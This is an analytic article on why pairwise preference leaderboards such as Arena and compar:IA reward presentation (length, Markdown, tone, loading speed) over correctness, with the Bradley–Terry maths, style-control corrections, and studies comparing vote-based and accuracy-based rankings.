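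One likely reason is that the larger model took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the smaller one, and several participants complained about the wait. Disliking a slow assistant is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the code. Zhuo and colleagues removed this influence from their site by showing the results only after both models had finished.

The suggestions people kept were a better guide than the ones they first accepted. In the version of the experiment where models suggested code as people typed, participants accepted fewer suggestions from CodeLlama-34b than from CodeLlama-7b. But over the next minute, they were more likely to leave the accepted suggestions from the larger model unchanged in their programs. By then they had begun to use the code, which Arena's voters typically have not done when they vote.

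A platform can find out why someone chose a wrong answer by asking about correctness separately. Kabir and colleagues had participants rate the correctness of each answer before picking a favourite, and Zhuo and colleagues let voters judge correctness separately. A voter who prefers a wrong answer despite marking it as wrong values something else about it, while one who marks it as correct has missed the error. If the question also allowed "I can't tell", people who couldn't check could say so instead of guessing.

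## How style decides votes

Voters named a winner in 56% of the mathematics pairs in which Jung and colleagues found both replies correct. Correctness can't have decided these roughly 800 votes, which are more than twice the approximately 365 votes that went to the correct reply in pairs with only one.

Voters seem to have noticed that these pairs were close, because they named a winner less often than in Arena votes overall. They named a winner more often even in votes on bare greetings (79%). Many of the greeting votes are probably whims, but two correct solutions to an equation can differ in ways that matter to the reader.

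### Two correct answers, different styles

Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for such differences. They gave it 100 randomly chosen examples at a time, ten times over, asked for recurring traits, and merged the results into six:

- Conciseness: the reply gives the answer with little explanation.
- Elaboration: it adds context beyond the minimum.
- Structure richness: it uses steps, headings or tables.
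- Reasoning with derivation: it shows the intermediate steps.
- Rigorous assumption handling: it examines constraints, edge cases and ambiguities.
- User-oriented interaction: it asks follow-up questions or offers clarification.

GPT-5.2 then compared the two replies in each pair and assigned each trait to one, both or neither. Jung and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of traits the replies shared by the number that at least one of them had. For example, if one reply is concise and structured, and the other is elaborate and structured and shows its derivation, they share one of four traits and their overlap is 0.25.

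In pairs where both replies were correct and voters still named a winner, the average overlap was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for replies paired at random. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the winning reply stood out in style. A better comparison would be the overlap in pairs that voters called ties, which the paper doesn't report. The labelling may also have lowered the figure. GPT-5.2 saw both replies together and had to say which was concise and which elaborate, so it may have assigned opposite traits to replies that were fairly similar. The randomly paired replies came from different pairs, so they were never labelled against each other.

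Half of the winning replies were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had a rich structure. Conciseness and elaboration are near opposites, so voters don't all reward the same thing. Some of this variety may come from differences between questions. Someone who asks for 15% of 80 probably wants "12", while someone stuck on an integral wants the steps. But if every pair had one concise reply and one elaborate one, random voting would also make about half the winners concise. Showing whether either trait helps a reply win would require knowing how common it was among the losing replies, which the paper doesn't report.

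Votes for one language model, minimax-m1, seem to have depended on something besides correctness. It ranked 19th in votes overall but first in votes on mathematics, where it ranked fourth in accuracy. Jung and colleagues credit its mix of concise answers, clear structure and derivations. That is plausible, but the model can differ from its rivals in many other ways, and concise replies may also contain neater reasoning. Isolating the effect of presentation would require showing voters the same words presented in two ways.

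### The same words shown differently

A French government arena, compar:IA, accidentally varied how quickly replies arrived. From March 2026, to save money, it sometimes answered a repeated prompt with an earlier reply from the same model, choosing at random between this stored reply and a fresh one. Stored replies were supposed to appear gradually, like fresh ones, but a software fault shortened the pauses. The median stored reply arrived in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh reply.

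In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used the random choice as an experiment. Among votes that named a winner, appearing all at once lowered a reply's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points compared with a fresh reply to the same prompt. Across 265 texts that had won or lost votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when it unfolded on the screen and 29% when it appeared all at once.

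Voters on compar:IA can attach labels to their choice. When the same text appeared at once, they labeled it "complete" less often, by 23 points, and "incorrect" more often, by 7 points. Voters choose these optional labels along with their vote, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. But the text was the same, so its accuracy can't explain the difference in "incorrect" labels.

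The voters' prompts were often very simple, such as asking for the capital of France, and the ten most common prompts made up 62% of the replies in the random draw. The effect might be smaller for a long proof that people have to study, although in this data it was larger for longer replies. Part of the effect came from the contrast with a neighbouring reply that was still being written, since the drop in thumbs-up reactions was about half as large when both replies appeared at once. An arena that delivers every reply the same way would avoid most of this problem, but its replies would still differ in length and formatting.

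### How style control works

In its August 2024 post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the group then behind Arena, introduced a statistical correction for those differences. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many people's experience suggested otherwise. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: a reply's length and the number of headings, bold passages and lists it contains. Most models write the last three in Markdown, a simple markup language that chat sites turn into formatted text.

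In the adjusted model, the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two language models, each z is the difference between the replies on one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. Fitting the equation to the votes estimates all the strengths and weights together. The leaderboard ranks the language models by β alone.

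For length, z starts as (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the total length. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) is therefore 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

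Length had a weight of 0.249. If two models are equally strong and their replies match in formatting, a reply that is one standard deviation longer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.249), or 56%. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, so a one-standard-deviation increase in any one of them raises an even chance of winning to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 because long replies tend to contain more lists, and the weight then included some of the effect of length.

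The correction moved some well-known models a long way. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place.

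In some datasets, other style features are more strongly associated with winning than length is. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the same method to about 137,000 French votes from compar:IA. Among formatting features, bold text had the strongest association, with each additional standard deviation corresponding to 19% higher odds of winning. After they added length and several measures of language to the model, the figure for bold fell to 11%, compared with 8% for length and 17% for a varied vocabulary. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which had only 795 votes, lists and bold text also had larger weights than length. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' votes, also includes the presence of citations as a feature.

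An older count of Arena votes, made without regression, also found that voters tended to prefer longer and more formatted replies. In Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), *From Lists to Emojis*, the preferred replies averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160, and the preferred ones had bold text and lists more often. Zhang's group then tested language models on pairs of replies that differed only in one kind of formatting. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text about 90% of the time. The test didn't include people, so it doesn't show how they would have voted.

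### Tone and waiting time

Arena later extended style control to emojis and tone. It had a Google model sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell after the correction, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena's instructions defined a neutral tone as calm, factual and objective, which many people would want in an answer about tax. Neutral replies lost to replies in every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These win rates combine all kinds of prompts and don't account for the possibility that the more cheerful models were also better.

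People may care less about tone when they have nothing to compare it with. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared ratings from people who used a friendly chatbot with ratings from people who used a direct one. The friendly version scored 6.16 for helpfulness and the direct one 5.98, but neither this difference nor the difference in preference was statistically significant. Someone voting between two replies sees both tones, which might give tone more influence.

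The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, run by Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Users chat with a model of their choice and occasionally compare its next reply with one from another model. The left-hand reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These rates are not adjusted for model strength, so part of the gap may come from stronger models writing longer replies.

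Scale AI's version of style control covers length, Markdown and loading time. Controlling for all three moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Markdown's effect was clearest for OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text when Scale AI called it through the API. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. A developer could have changed much of that formatting with an instruction, without making o3 any better at answering questions.

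Slower replies also did better, and Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. Chen and colleagues' larger study gives some reason to doubt this. Among replies that appeared gradually on the screen, those that took longer than usual for their length didn't win noticeably more often, and the study's estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points when the wait doubles. More likely, slow replies differ in some other way that Scale AI's statistical model doesn't measure, a possibility Scale AI also allows for.

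### Answers with planted flaws

All the style-control results come from replies whose accuracy nobody checked. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) instead chose which flaws each answer would have. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways: correctly, with one of three degrees of factual error, with spelling mistakes, or with bad grammar, each at about 100 words and at about 50. They checked the answers by hand and edited any that lacked the intended flaw.

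Some of the errors were obvious. In response to a question about how to deal with stress, one answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Wu and Aji left out mathematics and coding because those answers take more effort to judge.

Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers, who made 5,280 comparisons and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each one. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji call these twenty people experts, though their expertise was in English and not in the subjects of the questions. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings, which started at 1,000 for every kind of answer.

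| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

The crowd rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points above a short correct one, which means the long answer would win about 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Experts rated the short correct answer higher, and their ratings imply that it would win about 69% of the time. The experts' ratings are rough because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but the gap between these two is large.

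Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than brevity or bad grammar, but the judges differed somewhat. The crowd's ratings support the conclusion well for brevity but only weakly for grammar, because answers with major errors and answers with bad grammar were only 10 points apart. Experts rated answers with bad grammar far above those with major factual errors, and were lenient only towards minor errors. GPT-4 did penalise bad grammar more heavily than major errors.

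GPT-4 judged answers better when it was asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When it gave a single overall rating, a long answer with several minor errors scored 1,206 and a short correct one scored 1,096. When it was asked only about accuracy, the short correct answer scored higher, 1,158 to 993. Crowd raters still scored the answer with errors above the correct one on accuracy, 1,036 to 963, so asking them about accuracy separately evidently didn't make them check the facts.

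### Style control as a remedy

Style control uses counts of tokens, headings and similar features, but no information about whether an answer is right. If two replies have the same counts, every z is zero and the correction does nothing. If the two cake-pan replies had been equally long and had the same formatting, the vote for the wrong one would have helped its model just as much with style control as without it. Surge AI blamed that vote on a confident manner, which isn't one of the features.

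The correction also applies one average weight to voters and tasks that differ, so it adjusts some replies too much and others too little. In the French data, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning when people asked for advice and 28% higher odds when they asked for code, but with no clear advantage for translation or mathematics. The increase was 30% after a single question and 7% in longer conversations.

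Adjusting votes for length can also remove credit that a model deserves. Suppose a model asked to solve x² = 9 sometimes gives only 3 and sometimes gives both 3 and −3, with a line of explanation. The complete replies are longer, and they win more often because they are correct. The regression attributes part of that success to length, and then takes the same credit away from a rival whose replies are longer because it always gives both solutions. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, and gives the example that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

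Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before replying, fell from second to seventh place when Scale AI corrected for loading time alone. Yet on difficult prompts, the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones. If the extra time made those answers better, correcting for it removes credit for part of the improvement.

Uncorrected votes are biased too. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a longer but equally accurate reply wins 60% of the time, which suggests that voters favor length beyond any accuracy that comes with it. A correction helps if it removes more bias than information about quality.

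Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing compar:IA's rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on arena votes. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation across 32 models fell from 0.753 to 0.741, and to 0.664 when they also corrected for length and language. The changes from the formatting correction are all small enough to be chance, so they don't show that it makes the ranking less accurate, but they don't suggest that it makes it more accurate either. *RSI Arena* reports a similar result for ten models, with a correlation between votes and benchmark progress of 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after it.

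The French test did not cover the largest changes in rank. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, but the main benchmark comparison had no matching score for the model. Many people would find first place more believable than 47th, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this belief comes from what people already thought of the model, so it can't independently confirm the new rank. The same caution applies to Claude's rise on Arena in 2024.

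There is also a case for leaving style in the ranking, because clarity is part of a good answer. A valid proof is of little use to a student who can't follow it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply material. A voter who prefers the better organised of two correct solutions may well be choosing the one that will teach them more. Many of the roughly 800 votes between correct mathematics answers could be sensible for this reason.

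This defence is weaker when one answer is wrong, because headings that help a reader remember the right method would presumably also help them remember a wrong one. It also doesn't cover the stored replies on compar:IA. Both versions were equally well organised once they had finished loading, but voters still called one of them incorrect more often.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between a model's two positions means that its ranking depends heavily on presentation, but doesn't show which position is right. An arena could also randomly assign voters to see the same reply with or without its formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and Markdown. If such a trial included replies known to be wrong, it could measure how many extra votes a wrong answer gains from bold text and headings.

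## How votes become a ranking and what accuracy is worth in it

A single vote has almost no effect on a leaderboard built from nine million votes, even if the voter misses an error or prefers the tidier of two correct answers. Many such votes may change the ranking, depending on how Arena combines them and how often the two replies differ in correctness.

### From votes to points

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths, ξ:

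P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B))

This is the style-control equation without the style terms. Fitting it means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss for each side. Arena's makers switched to this method in December 2023 from the Elo system, which adjusts ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. Weighting recent games suits chess players, who improve with time, but most language models stay the same after release.

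A plain win rate is simpler but treats every win alike. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark that reports both measures, notes that a win against a strong opponent adds more to a Bradley–Terry score than a win against a weak one. This matters on Arena because models there don't all face the same mix of opponents. Chiang and colleagues also weighted the votes so that pairs of models the site showed often would not dominate the scores. They did not weight by prompt, so the subjects users ask about most still count most.

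Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where R is a model's score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. Arena says it converts strengths to scores by multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, and calls this step purely cosmetic. The conversion gives this scale if the strengths are base-ten logarithms.

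A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points. A model that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so the model leads by about 70 points.

Leads at the top are much smaller than that. On 22 November 2026, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard, so the top model would beat the fifteenth in only about 55% of votes.

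### What an accuracy gap is worth

Suppose A and B answer the same verifiable prompts, with accuracies p_A and p_B. Let x be the share of prompts that only A answers correctly and y the share that only B does. On the remaining share, C, both are correct or both are wrong, so these pairs are non-discriminative.

In a discriminative pair, voters pick the correct answer with probability a. In the non-discriminative pairs, A gets a share s of the wins. A tie counts as half a win in both kinds of pair.

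A's overall share of the wins is then

P(A wins) = xa + y(1 − a) + Cs

Since x, y and C add up to 1, one half equals ½(x + y + C). Subtracting this from both sides gives

P(A wins) − ½ = (x − y)(a − ½) + C(s − ½)

The prompts that both models answer correctly add the same amount to each model's accuracy, so x − y is simply p_A − p_B. Therefore

**P(A wins) − ½ = (p_A − p_B)(a − ½) + C(s − ½)**

The first term is the contribution of accuracy. The second covers everything that sways voters when correctness can't, such as length, layout and tone. The equation assumes that a is the same whichever model is right.

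As an illustration, let A be 90% accurate and B 80%, so that B makes twice as many mistakes. Take C = 0.77 and a = 0.74, the averages from Jung and colleagues' mathematics votes, and suppose that neither model has an advantage in style. Out of 1,000 prompts, the votes would divide like this:

| Pair | Prompts | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A correct | 165 | 122 | 43 |
| Only B correct | 65 | 17 | 48 |
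| Both correct or both wrong | 770 | 385 | 385 |
| Total | 1,000 | 524 | 476 |

A wins 52.4% of the votes, which gives it a lead of about 17 rating points. If voters slightly prefer B's style and B wins 55% of the pairs in which correctness doesn't separate the two answers, A's share falls to 48.6% and its rating falls to about 10 points below B's. B needs to win only 53.1% of those pairs to tie with A.

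That change in style moves A by 27 points. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard of 22 November, a loss of that size would have dropped the top model from first place to ninth.

Even voters who always recognised the correct answer would give A only a small lead. If style were neutral, A would win just 55% of their votes, because 77% of the votes compare two replies that are both right or both wrong. With B's advantage in style, A would win 51.2%, which would put the models in the right order but only 8 rating points apart.

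The value of a is uncertain because Jung's 74% may count ties as misses, while this equation counts them as half a win. If 10% of the votes were ties, a would be 0.79 and A would win 52.9% with neutral style.

The assumption that a is the same for both models probably fails too, because an appealing style should help B when B is wrong as well as when both are right. If voters chose the correct answer 70% of the time when it was A's and 78% when it was B's, A's share would fall from 52.4% to 51.5%, even if style had no effect on votes in non-discriminative pairs.

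### When models solve the same prompts

A can gain from accuracy only on discriminative pairs, where one reply is right and the other wrong, so the gap in accuracy can't exceed the share of such pairs. That share shrinks as language models improve and solve more of the same prompts. The next table shows the best case for A, in which A is right in every discriminative pair. Voters still choose the correct answer 74% of the time.

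| Non-discriminative pairs | A's win rate with neutral style | Share of those pairs B needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| 77% | 55.5% | 57.2% |
| 90% | 52.4% | 52.7% |
| 95% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| 99% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

At 95%, a slight preference for B can cancel A's whole advantage in accuracy, and few people would notice that preference in their own votes. Harder prompts would bring the share back down, unless they were so hard that both models failed, but Arena lets its users choose the prompts.

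Voters seem to declare more draws on easy queries. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws were 37% more likely on queries rated very easy and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. They suggest that a draw often reflects the query more than the relative strength of the models. When they stopped adjusting ratings after draws, their predictions of the votes became 1–3% more accurate.

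Leaving ties out would widen the gaps in the illustration without changing the order. If voters name a winner in 56% of the non-discriminative pairs, as Jung's voters did when both answers were correct, A's lead with neutral style grows from 17 points to 25, and its deficit when B has the better style grows from 10 points to 15.

An experiment without voters shows how much the non-discriminative pairs can matter. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared nine programs that label online comments as toxic or harmless. Each program gives a comment a score from 0 to 1, and the program whose score is closer to the correct label wins. If two programs both flag a toxic comment, one with 0.9 and the other with 1, the second wins although both are right.

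The resulting Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with the programs' accuracy. Some programs gave only 0 or 1, and they won a disproportionate number of comparisons because they appeared certain. When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every number to 0 or 1, which did not change any program's accuracy, 88% of the comparisons became ties and the correlation rose to 0.93.

A second dataset, on the sentiment of film reviews, gave the opposite result, with a correlation of 0.90 when confidence could decide a comparison and 0.69 after rounding. Rankings of eight or nine programs are rough evidence, and the "correct" toxicity labels were the programs' own majority vote. Still, both results fit the equation, since a tie-breaker does little harm if the more accurate models also tend to win on it and a great deal if they don't.

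Style can reasonably count for more as the gap in accuracy closes. Someone choosing between two models that are both right 99% of the time may as well take the clearer one. But the remaining 1% could include a wrong dose or a misplaced decimal point in an invoice, and a pairwise vote doesn't record how bad the losing answer was. In another test, Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of some text generators' outputs. Scores that measure the distance from a reference text put the damaged generators near the bottom, but the Bradley–Terry ranking hardly changed.

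### Noise and bias

If Arena collected the same number of votes again, the noise in a result would change but the bias would remain.

Suppose B's style is slightly more popular, so A's expected share of the votes is 48.6%. After 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and either model could be ahead. After 100,000 votes, it is about 0.3 points, and B, the less accurate model, is almost certainly ahead. The extra votes make the ranking more precise, but it is still in the wrong order for accuracy.

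Arena's margins shrink in the same way. On one version of its text leaderboard, a model with 3,309 votes had a margin of ±13 points, one with 15,792 had ±7, and one with 64,350 had ±4. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many votes. Arena uses these margins to publish a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold if the true scores lay anywhere within their margins.

These intervals allow for chance in who happened to vote and on what. Chiang and colleagues chose a method that remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry equation doesn't describe the votes exactly, but the intervals still only measure how precisely the scores summarise people's preferences. Arena tells users in its FAQ that more votes make the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes do reduce noise, but whether they make the leaderboard more representative depends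 on who casts them and what those voters ask.

Noise alone can make a small lead in votes hard to detect. With neutral style, A's expected share is 52.4%, and it would take about 1,700 votes between the two models for the margin of error to shrink to A's 2.4-point lead over an even split. Someone with an answer key could expect to separate them with fewer than 100 prompts, because a 10-point gap in accuracy is much easier to detect.

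Adding judges can make a majority vote less accurate if most of them make the same mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed how students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous images, and majority votes missed more. In most of the other conditions, where individuals were usually right, majorities did better than individuals.

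If three people are each independently right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.4, that is 35%.

Arena seldom collects several votes on the same two replies, so the comparison with majority voting is loose. But the equation for A's win rate has the same threshold. If a is below one half, the accuracy term is negative and the more accurate model loses votes for being right. For mathematics as a whole, an a of 0.74 is well above one half, but it could be lower for errors that make an answer look better, such as giving a confident figure when only a range is justified.

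### The mix of prompts

The equation so far covers only verifiable prompts, but the overall leaderboard also counts votes on prompts such as poems, greetings and travel plans. The mix of prompts can therefore change the ranking even if the models and voters stay the same. Suppose one model wins 60% of the votes against its rival on verifiable prompts and 48% on the rest. It wins 49.2% overall and ranks below its rival if 10% of the prompts are verifiable, but wins 51.6% and ranks above it if 30% are.

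Mathematics prompts received 726,401 of the 9,241,799 votes on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November, or about 8%. If 35% of those prompts had a definite answer, as in Jung's data, checkable mathematics would make up just under 3% of all votes. A's 2.4-point advantage with neutral style, applied to those votes alone, would amount to about half a point on the overall scale. Software and IT prompts received 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, so correctness probably affects the overall ranking more through code than through mathematics.

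In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry scores put a first and f last, although f is the favourite of 40% of users. They note that the groups can also stand for different tasks. If 40% of the prompts were code and the rest were chat, the best model for code could come last on the overall leaderboard.

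Jung and colleagues found a milder version of this in the 2025 Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but only 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building web pages, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain those wins, and its explanations consistently cited Claude's correctness and precision with structured data. This is plausible, since one misplaced column can spoil the result of a data-processing task. But the explanations were produced after the votes, and nobody had checked the answers against a key. The overall ranking is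 also out of date, since Claude models held eight of the top fifteen places on both the text and the mathematics leaderboards in November 2026.

MiniMax-M1 ranked first in mathematics by votes and fourth by accuracy, which shows broad agreement between votes and correct answers. This agreement was mostly hard to see in its overall rank of 19th, because mathematics is a small part of the overall ranking.

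Accuracy can't easily explain the size of MiniMax-M1's lead, however. The model won 138 mathematics votes and lost 30, a win rate of 82% with ties excluded. With Jung's average figures, a model that was right in every discriminative pair but had no advantage in style would win about 58% of such votes, or 67% if voters never made a mistake. So either voters also liked how MiniMax-M1 presented its answers, or it faced weaker opponents and harder prompts than average. Its win rate was especially high in advanced number theory, where more pairs may well have been discriminative.

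MiniMax-M1's first place may not be reliable. Jung and colleagues ranked models by win rate instead of Bradley–Terry scores, and adjusted for small samples but not for the strength of opponents. On Arena's own mathematics leaderboard in November 2026, MiniMax-M1 was 208th of 410. Newer models account for much of that fall, but OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was 90th and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 104th.

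## When preference rankings match accuracy rankings

A judge that often picks the wrong answer, or chooses between two right ones by their layout, can still rank models in nearly the same order as an answer key would. The strongest evidence comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026), which ranked the same language models by accuracy and by pairwise comparisons made without an answer key. The two rankings mostly agreed. The comparisons came from LLM judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers in place of people.

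### Two rankings of the same models

Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with known answers. GSM8K (school mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions) already asked for free-form answers. MMLU-Pro (many college subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and some of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) are multiple-choice. The style of a one-letter answer can't sway a judge, so Remeli and Hardt removed the options and had the models write out their answers. They left out questions that make no sense without options, such as those asking for the odd one out.

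On each benchmark, the judge compared answers from between 10 and 27 models, two at a time. It saw the question and both answers, but no reference answer, and was asked "which answer are you more confident in that it answers the question correctly?" It could not call a tie. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the choices into scores for ranking the models, as on Arena.

To compare the two rankings, take every possible pair of models. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement, is

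τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and Kendall's distance is

(1 − τ) / 2 = D / (C + D)

The distance is the share of model pairs in the wrong order. It is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for a random order and 100% for a reversed one.

The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The table gives its results, with the number of misplaced pairs calculated from the reported distances.

| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models | Pairs in the wrong order | Kendall's distance |
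|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 66 | 4 | 6% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 351 | 26 | 7.4% |
| BBH | 13 | 78 | 6 | 7.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 45 | 4 | 8.9% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 55 | 11 | 20% |

The first four results are very good for a method that uses no answer key. They also didn't require every possible comparison. On GSM8K, Remeli and Hardt collected about 100,000, less than a quarter of the total. The agreement might have been slightly closer if they had measured accuracy on free-form answers throughout. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, they compared a ranking based on written answers with one based on multiple-choice accuracy, and some models may be better at one format than the other.

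### The hard case

The paper's abstract reports a Spearman correlation, another measure of how well two rankings agree, above 0.9. In their conference slides, Remeli and Hardt give a Kendall's tau above 0.79 for "all benchmarks", but 0.79 is the average tau over the five benchmarks. SimpleQA falls below both figures. Its tau was about 0.6, and with 11 of 55 pairs in the wrong order, its Spearman correlation can't be higher than about 0.87.

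SimpleQA is also the benchmark closest to the situation where people would want this method, in which nobody has an answer key and the judge can't answer the questions either. When gpt-oss-20b answered the SimpleQA questions itself, it got only 4.9% right. On the other four benchmarks, it scored in the top half.

Remeli and Hardt compared the pairwise method with direct grading, in which the same judge sees one answer at a time and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, direct grading by gpt-oss-20b put 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as pairwise comparison did. They repeated the test with four other judges. The distances for those four judges are calculated from the reported values of tau.

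| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Distance, pairwise | Distance, direct grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Pairwise comparison ranked the models better than direct grading did for three of the four weak judges, although for gpt-oss-120b the difference was small. But with phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it, the pairwise rankings were not far from a random order. The only judge that could answer most of the questions, o3, ranked the models almost perfectly by grading them directly.

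The comparison between the two methods was also a little uneven because some models often declined to answer. Claude models did so on 36% to 62% of the questions. Remeli and Hardt dropped those replies from the pairwise comparisons, but the direct grader had to recognise them. Phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which penalised models for declining. Remeli and Hardt attribute Phi-4's poor direct ranking to this mistake, and a grader told which replies to skip might have done much better.

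gpt-oss-20b produced better rankings on average by pairwise comparison than by direct grading, but only because of SimpleQA. On the other four benchmarks, direct grading was slightly better. Phi-4's results support pairwise comparison more strongly. Averaged over all five benchmarks, its pairwise rankings had 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 48% for its direct rankings, which were hardly better than chance.

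### Why pairs without a right choice still helped

About 58% of the comparisons were non-discriminative, with both answers right or both wrong. When Remeli and Hardt built rankings from these pairs alone, the average distance from the accuracy ranking was 16%, compared with 10% for all pairs. This was still much better than chance.

Using only discriminative pairs reduced the distance from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. It did not help on SimpleQA or GPQA Diamond, possibly because too few pairs were left.

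For non-discriminative pairs to help, the more accurate model must tend to win them for some reason other than accuracy. The style term then adds to the accuracy term, instead of subtracting from it, in the equation for what accuracy is worth in a vote. Remeli and Hardt identified one such reason, which they call echo. A model with this fault answers but then fails to stop, and either repeats its last sentence or invents further questions and answers them.

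A language model flagged echo in 65% of the replies on BBH, from none of GPT-4o's to 97.8% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In nearly half of the non-discriminative pairs, exactly one reply contained echo. More accurate models echoed less, so a judge that preferred replies without echo favoured those models even when both answers were right.

Remeli and Hardt ran an experiment with o3 as the judge to test whether echo itself changed the judge's choice, because a correlation like this doesn't show that. They took BBH pairs in which neither reply had echo and added it to one reply by appending the question and answer three more times.

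| Version | How often the judge chose reply A |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

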